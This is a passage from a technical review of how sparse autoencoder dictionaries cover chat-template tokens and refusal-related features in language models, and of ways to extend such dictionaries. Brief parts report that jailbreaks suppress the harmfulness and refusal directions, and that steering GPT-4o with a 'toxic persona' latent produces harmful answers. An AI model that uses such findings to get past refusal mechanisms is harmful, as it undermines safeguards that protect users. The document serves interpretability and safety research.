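Even if a dictionary misses the header, it may represent the parts of the request that lead to a refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) examines refusals by reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It uses harmful instructions with no template, with part of a template and with the full template, and keeps examples in which the model refuses all three versions. These models can therefore sometimes refuse without any template tokens, but the selected examples don't show how often removing the template would stop a refusal.

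The experimenters then changed individual parts of the input while keeping the model's written reasoning fixed, and measured how much the probabilities of the refusal's tokens changed. Some input tokens had an outsized effect. The paper treats them as possible shortcuts, where the model reacts to a word instead of the intention behind the request. A dictionary trained only on the content of messages could have latents for such words.

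In their study of personas, Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with four latents from an early layer, which made the model speak as the assistant. In conversations with several turns, this worked only if the steering covered at least part of a later user turn. Here too, the relevant computation seems to take place at least partly while the model processes the user's message.

A dictionary might have a good latent for harm but none for refusal, and the first can't substitute for the second. In the refusal experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the web-text dictionary had a latent that seemed to detect mentions of harm but was less useful for controlling refusals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different dimensions, and that a model can refuse an instruction it internally treats as harmless.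 *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the reply begins, so a researcher studying jailbreaks would want to see both at that point.

### Persona latents from plain documents

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o is the best-known counterexample to the blind-spot argument. Wang and colleagues trained its 2.1 million latents only on pretraining documents, yet some of these latents control the harmful behavior that chat models develop after training on bad advice.

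To find these latents, Wang and colleagues measured each latent's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after that training, and kept 1,000 whose strength had increased. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled harmful behavior while leaving the answers coherent. The most effective was a latent for a "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and decreasing it suppressed such answers in the harmful models. In web text, this latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks and offensive passages.

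Personas are an easy case because they are common in pretraining documents. The search also favored states that last for a whole reply, since Wang and colleagues averaged each latent over almost all of an example's tokens. In a 200-token example, a latent that activates at 10 on five template tokens and at zero elsewhere averages only 0.25, the same as a latent that activates at 0.25 on every token. A latent for a brief state could therefore change a lot and still rank low.

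Wang and colleagues show that a dictionary trained without template tokens can be useful for safety research, but it may still miss something by excluding them.

### No matched test

The direct way to measure the problem is to train dictionaries on the same chats with and without template tokens and compare the features they find. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

*Breaking the Block* comes closest to answering this question. Its dictionaries trained on separate chats with the full template had far less error on special tokens than those trained on packed web text, but the training sets also differed in text and packing. The gap was smaller for dictionaries trained on packed chats. It is unclear whether those chats kept the template, and if they did not, its absence may explain some of the smaller gap.

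A larger reconstruction error also doesn't necessarily mean that features are missing. In the comparison with equal sequence lengths, the dictionary trained on packed chats had 6 times as much error on special tokens but disturbed the model's predictions there only 1.8 times as much. We can't tell from either number whether the dictionary had a latent for refusal.

Excluding these tokens could plausibly make a dictionary miss safety-relevant features, but this risk has not yet been measured. It seems greatest for brief states, such as the one that precedes a refusal, in dictionaries trained on few or no assistant headers that follow harmful requests.

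## How can a dictionary be made to cover tokens it missed?

A dictionary can miss a feature because its training data had too few examples, because learning the feature would barely have reduced the loss, or because the encoder fails to activate a latent that exists. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends comparing data coverage, training objective and encoding accuracy separately. Otherwise, someone might collect millions of chats when the problem is a badly set threshold.

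### Finding the gap

The first step is to score each class of token separately, but even these scores can be misleading. Suppose chats average 100 tokens, so the line break that ends the assistant header makes up 1% of all tokens. Because this token never changes, its activations share a large component and differ between chats only in a small one. The made-up dictionary below reconstructs the shared component perfectly but none of the rest.

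| Tokens | Share | Variance around the mean of all tokens | Squared error | FVU, using that variance | FVU, using the class's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 99% | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Last header token | 1% | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 100 | 9.95 | 0.0995 | |

The reconstructed header is the same in every chat, yet including the header slightly improves the overall score. The header's own score also looks excellent if we divide its error by the variance around the mean of all tokens. Of that variance, 95 units come from the fixed distance between the header's average and that mean, and only 5 come from differences between chats. Dividing the error by those 5 units instead shows that the reconstruction misses the differences between chats.

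Experimenters can also measure splice loss separately for each class of token, by replacing activations at that class only and measuring the loss on the tokens that follow. Averaging over the whole text can hide a large local effect. If replacing the header's activations raises the loss by 1 on each of the first three tokens of the reply, the average over a 100-token chat rises by only 0.03.

Another test is to rebuild a known direction from the dictionary's latents, as *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* did with refusal. If rebuilding it takes many latents, the dictionary has spread the concept over them. If all the latents together can't rebuild it, the reconstruction is missing part of the concept.

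We can test whether the encoder is the problem by bypassing it. For each header activation, a search algorithm looks for the combination of, say, 50 latents that reconstructs it best. If the error is much lower than with the encoder, the dictionary has useful directions that the encoder isn't using. The search normally lowers the error somewhat on all tokens, so the drop on headers should be compared with the drop on ordinary words.

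O'Neill and colleagues, who trained the medical dictionaries mentioned earlier, examined what was left in the error. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx + c .$$

If the map predicts the error well on new activations, the dictionary has probably missed some directions that a better one could represent. The medical dictionaries' error was less predictable than Gemma Scope's. In the header example, the map would predict the error perfectly, because the error is the activation minus the header's average. An L1 penalty can also cause predictable error by shrinking every latent's strength, so a good fit doesn't prove that features are missing.

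### Giving missed tokens a larger share

Oversampling gives a kind of text or token more than its natural share of the training set. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early attempt with Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the dictionary of 34 million latents had few that were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix. Afterward, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens.

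Anthropic's team asked readers to treat such notes like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note doesn't measure what the dictionary lost on other subjects, and the new latents could partly reflect the style of the synthetic text.

By contrast, Smith and colleagues found no significant difference when they added harmful prompts to their fine-tuning data. Repeating the prompts more often didn't change this, and neither did resetting a proportion of the latents in case the existing ones were all "already taken". The two results are compatible, since a dictionary can gain more specific latents without getting better at detecting harm in general.

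What does oversampling take from the rest? Assume that ordinary words and header tokens have separate features, that all features are equally strong, and that within each class the feature of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r$. By the earlier rule, a dictionary covers the features with the highest overall frequency. It then divides its latents between the classes in proportion to their shares of the training set. This is what happens in a dictionary of 32,768 latents if we raise the header's share from 1% to 10%:

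| | Header share 1% | Header share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for header features | 328 | 3,277 |
| Latents for ordinary features | 32,440 | 29,491 |

Ordinary text loses 9% of its latents, but these represent its rarest features. Their combined frequency is only 0.9% of the total for the ordinary features the dictionary covered before. For the header, the total frequency of covered features rises by 36%. The loss is therefore small on average, although it still matters to someone who needs one of the 2,949 lost features. Features that occur in both classes would reduce the loss.

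Experiments with Specialized SAEs showed that getting the larger share by repeating the same text can also teach a dictionary the wrong thing.

### Specialized SAEs

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, proposed fine-tuning a general dictionary on text about one subject. The user supplies a small seed set, and software searches the model's pretraining corpus for similar text. They compared three ways to search:

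- **BM25** ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight.
- **Dense retrieval** turns texts into vectors with a separate neural network and picks those whose vectors are closest to the seed's.
- **TracIn** multiplies the gradient of the dictionary's loss on a candidate text by the gradient on the seed. A positive product means that a training step on the candidate should also reduce the loss on the seed. Because this is expensive, Muhamed and colleagues first cut the corpus to 1% with one of the other methods.

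The main test used a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. Starting from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, the researchers selected 13.9 million tokens of web text and fine-tuned the dictionary on them for 1,000 steps. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four graphics processors. The researchers measured how well the model predicted new physics papers when the dictionary's reconstructions replaced its activations, over a range of L0 values and averaged over three seeds. Selecting text with TracIn worked best, dense retrieval was a close second, and BM25 was third. All three beat fine-tuning on the unselected corpus, which is a good control because only the text differs.

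BM25 did much worse on a second test set, which contained questions and instructions about physics, perhaps because shared words don't reliably indicate a shared subject. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved scores on physics papers but worsened them on the second set. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary having learned the papers' format.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether better coverage helps to edit a model. They trained a small classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in both jobs. The table gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy, which was 24.4% before any editing.

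| Dictionary | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, then specialized | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialization helped a lot when the dictionary was small, but retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the full-size dictionary's advantage. This test also lacks the control from the physics experiment, a dictionary fine-tuned on the same amount of unselected text.

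Retrieval selects documents, not token positions, so it could find many texts that resemble harmful requests but few examples of the model's state before a refusal. Collecting those examples requires running the model on chats.

### A loss that favors badly reconstructed tokens

Fine-tuning on physics still favors the most common features of physics. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average over a batch of $N$ examples with

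$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}(x_i)} \right) .$$

As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each example's weight in the update is proportional to $e^{t\mathcal{L}(x_i)}$. In a batch with 99 examples at a loss of 0.1 and one at a loss of 1, the high-loss example has 1% of the weight without tilt, 48% at $t = 5$ and 99% at $t = 10$.

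The first experiment used a tilt of one billion to train a dictionary of 64 latents on a tiny language model trained on children's stories. With a tilt that large, effectively only the example with the largest error in each batch affected training. The maximum error and the error on rare tokens fell, while the average error rose slightly.

In the physics experiment, adding tilt gave more of the rare words a latent that promotes them. A language model given written explanations of the latents also predicted where they would be active more accurately for the tilted dictionary than for the unselected-text dictionary or the specialized dictionary without tilt. But the tilted latents were broader. Muhamed and colleagues recommend tilt for detecting rare concepts and the ordinary loss for controlling them precisely.

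The tilted loss has a serious weakness here because it gives larger errors more weight regardless of their importance. In the header example, the squared error is 5 at the header and 10 on ordinary words, so tilting would give the header less weight, even though the dictionary misses everything of interest there. A token with a massive activation could also take nearly all the weight. Dividing each class's error by its variance before tilting might avoid both problems.

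### Extending an existing dictionary

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to extend a dictionary. Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma Scope on chats improved the detection of harmful requests about as much as training from scratch on chats. Results were similar whether they started from the finished dictionary or an earlier checkpoint. They recommend training on pretraining text and then fine-tuning on a little chat data, the approach McDougall and colleagues later used for Gemma Scope 2. Resetting latents before fine-tuning lowered interpretability scores, possibly because the new latents had much less training than the ones they replaced.

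The danger is that the dictionary forgets. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoided this by freezing the old dictionary and training a second one on its errors. The second dictionary reads the same activation $x$ but learns to output the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$\hat{e} = W'_{\text{dec}}\, \sigma(W'_{\text{enc}}\, x + b'), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e},$$

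where $\sigma$ is the rule that keeps only a few latents active. The output has no constant term, so the second dictionary changes nothing when none of its latents are active.

Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, to a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B. They compared this with other methods, training each on a billion tokens per subject. Here are the results for United Nations debates and for general web text:

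| Method | Variance explained, debates | L0, debates | Variance explained, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 69% | 56 | 71.9% | 50 |
| Second dictionary on the errors | 77.4% | 61 | 71.9% | 50 |
| 1,024 new latents, trained with the old ones frozen | 77.4% | 64 | 71.6% | 52 |
| 1,024 most changed latents from a fine-tuned copy | 70.3% | 57 | 71.9% | 50 |
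| Fine-tuning the whole dictionary | 85.0% | 50 | 51.5% | 81 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best dictionary for the debates but badly damaged its performance on general text. Training a second dictionary on the errors kept the original performance, and adding new latents nearly did too. On chemistry and Russian text, the added latents explained slightly more variance than the second dictionary, but more latents were active.

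Small differences in these scores may be noise. Koriagin and colleagues reported three different scores on general text, 71.2%, 71.3% and 71.5%, for what appears to be the same combination of second dictionaries for all three subjects.

The largest gains came where the original training text was least suitable. Variance explained on Russian rose from 45.5% to 72.5%, and the model's loss with the reconstructions in place fell from 4.72 to 2.06. Llama Scope started higher on Russian, at 65.7%, and rose only to 71.3%.

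Koriagin and colleagues found that a second dictionary trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, while after 200 million tokens the change was below 1%. This loss wouldn't show up in scores on the new subject alone.

Koriagin and colleagues extended dictionaries to new subjects, and the same method could add a second dictionary for one kind of token, such as headers. Der and colleagues got 1.58 million assistant turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with a header, which looks just enough for a second dictionary of 1,024 latents. That would need about 1.3 million headers at 1,250 different activations per latent, the ratio from the data-scaling study that Koriagin also led. Training a new dictionary of 32,768 latents instead would need about 40 million. However, the ratio comes from much wider dictionaries trained on web text, and reaching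 200 million training examples would mean using each header over a hundred times. Koriagin and colleagues' scaling results suggest that so much repetition is inefficient.

A second dictionary trained on the old one's errors can't gather a concept that the old dictionary has spread over many latents, because the errors contain little of it. It can also learn the wrong direction for a feature that the old dictionary partly covers. In the earlier example of two features sharing a latent, that latent lay 57 degrees from the template feature. The part of the feature left in the error is perpendicular to the latent, so the second dictionary would learn a direction 33 degrees away from the true one.

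### Separate and wider dictionaries

A separate dictionary doesn't need to preserve anything from a general one. O'Neill and colleagues trained theirs for 49 million tokens on about 195,000 medical questions, far less data than Gemma Scope used. Their largest dictionary, with about a million latents, had only 47 training tokens per latent, so some of those latents may be poorly trained. The latents also don't correspond in any fixed way to those in a general dictionary, so a researcher has to label them again and can't easily follow one feature from medical text to other text.

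Widening the dictionary makes sense when nobody knows what is missing, but it is an inefficient way to cover a known gap. In the simplified calculation above, giving header features 3,277 latents without changing their 1% share takes a dictionary ten times as wide. In Koriagin and colleagues' scaling study, the number of different activations needed roughly doubled with each doubling of width. If that trend continues beyond the 128,000 latents they tested, ten times the width would need about 400 million activations instead of 40 million. Storing them for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 3 terabytes instead of 0.3.

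The extra latents may also be unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether latents stay active when the text is paraphrased. In a TopK dictionary with 12,288 latents, common latents nearly always stayed active, but rare ones did only about 58% of the time, less often than in narrower dictionaries. The activations of rare latents are often just above the top-$k$ cutoff, so a small change in wording pushes them below it.

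| Method | Main cost | Effect on the original text | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling in a new training run | A full training run | Loses some rare features | The makers know the gap before training |
| Fine-tuning | A short run | Can be severe without some of the original text | The dictionary is moving to a new use |
| Second dictionary on the errors | A billion tokens per subject in the tests | Below 1% after enough training | Users rely on the old latents and their labels |
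| Separate dictionary | About 50 million tokens in the medical study | None, since the old one stays as it was | All the work concerns one subject or kind of token |
| Wider dictionary | Data and storage grow with width | Usually improves | Nobody knows what is missing |

None of these methods helps with masked tokens unless the new training data includes them.

### Checking that new latents are real

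Koriagin and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their second dictionaries found something new. Their latents for debates were less similar in direction to the original ones than the competing methods' latents were. A language model given explanations of their chemistry latents predicted where those latents were active with a score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for latents from the original dictionary.

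Neither result is strong evidence. A random direction would also differ from all the old ones. The new latents were scored on chemistry text and the old ones on web pages, and chemistry may simply be easier to describe. High scores are also possible without much learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.88 for dictionaries whose directions stayed close to their random starting values, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

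A better control is a second dictionary of the same size, trained on the errors on an equal amount of general text. If this dictionary improves the scores on headers just as much, the gain comes from having more latents rather than from the choice of tokens. Real latents should also recur across seeds more often than the baseline for that kind of text.

The most useful tests use examples left out of training. A latent meant to signal a harmful request should work on chats in a different style, as Muhamed and colleagues tested with physics instructions, and stay inactive after harmless requests on the same subject. If the training data is synthetic, the test chats should come from real users. Removing the latent should change the model's behavior more than removing an equally large random component at the same tokens. If the aim was to cover refusal, the extended dictionary should rebuild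 the refusal direction with fewer latents than the original dictionary needed.

### What a release should report

Most of these repairs would be easier if dictionaries came with a proper account of their tokens. McDougall and colleagues, for example, give no separate scores for turn markers or assistant headers in Gemma Scope 2. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that even their scaling study, which is about training data, doesn't fully specify dataset versions or how they split the data.

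A release should state:

- the documents, with dataset versions and the share of tokens from each source
- one complete training sequence as the model received it, with every template token visible and every dropped position marked
- the sequence length, whether sequences contain several documents, and whether attention crosses between them
- the exact training mask, including any norm cutoff and the layers it applies to
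- the number of different activations, how often training reused them, and the random seed
- the normalization that users must apply
- a count of the training examples in each class of token, such as BOS, turn markers, role names, line breaks between turns and ordinary words
- L0, FVU and splice loss for each class, with FVU measured against that class's own variance, and a note on what the splice did at masked positions

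A company that can't publish its proprietary text can still publish all of the counts, including how many assistant headers the text contained and how many of those followed a request that the model refused.
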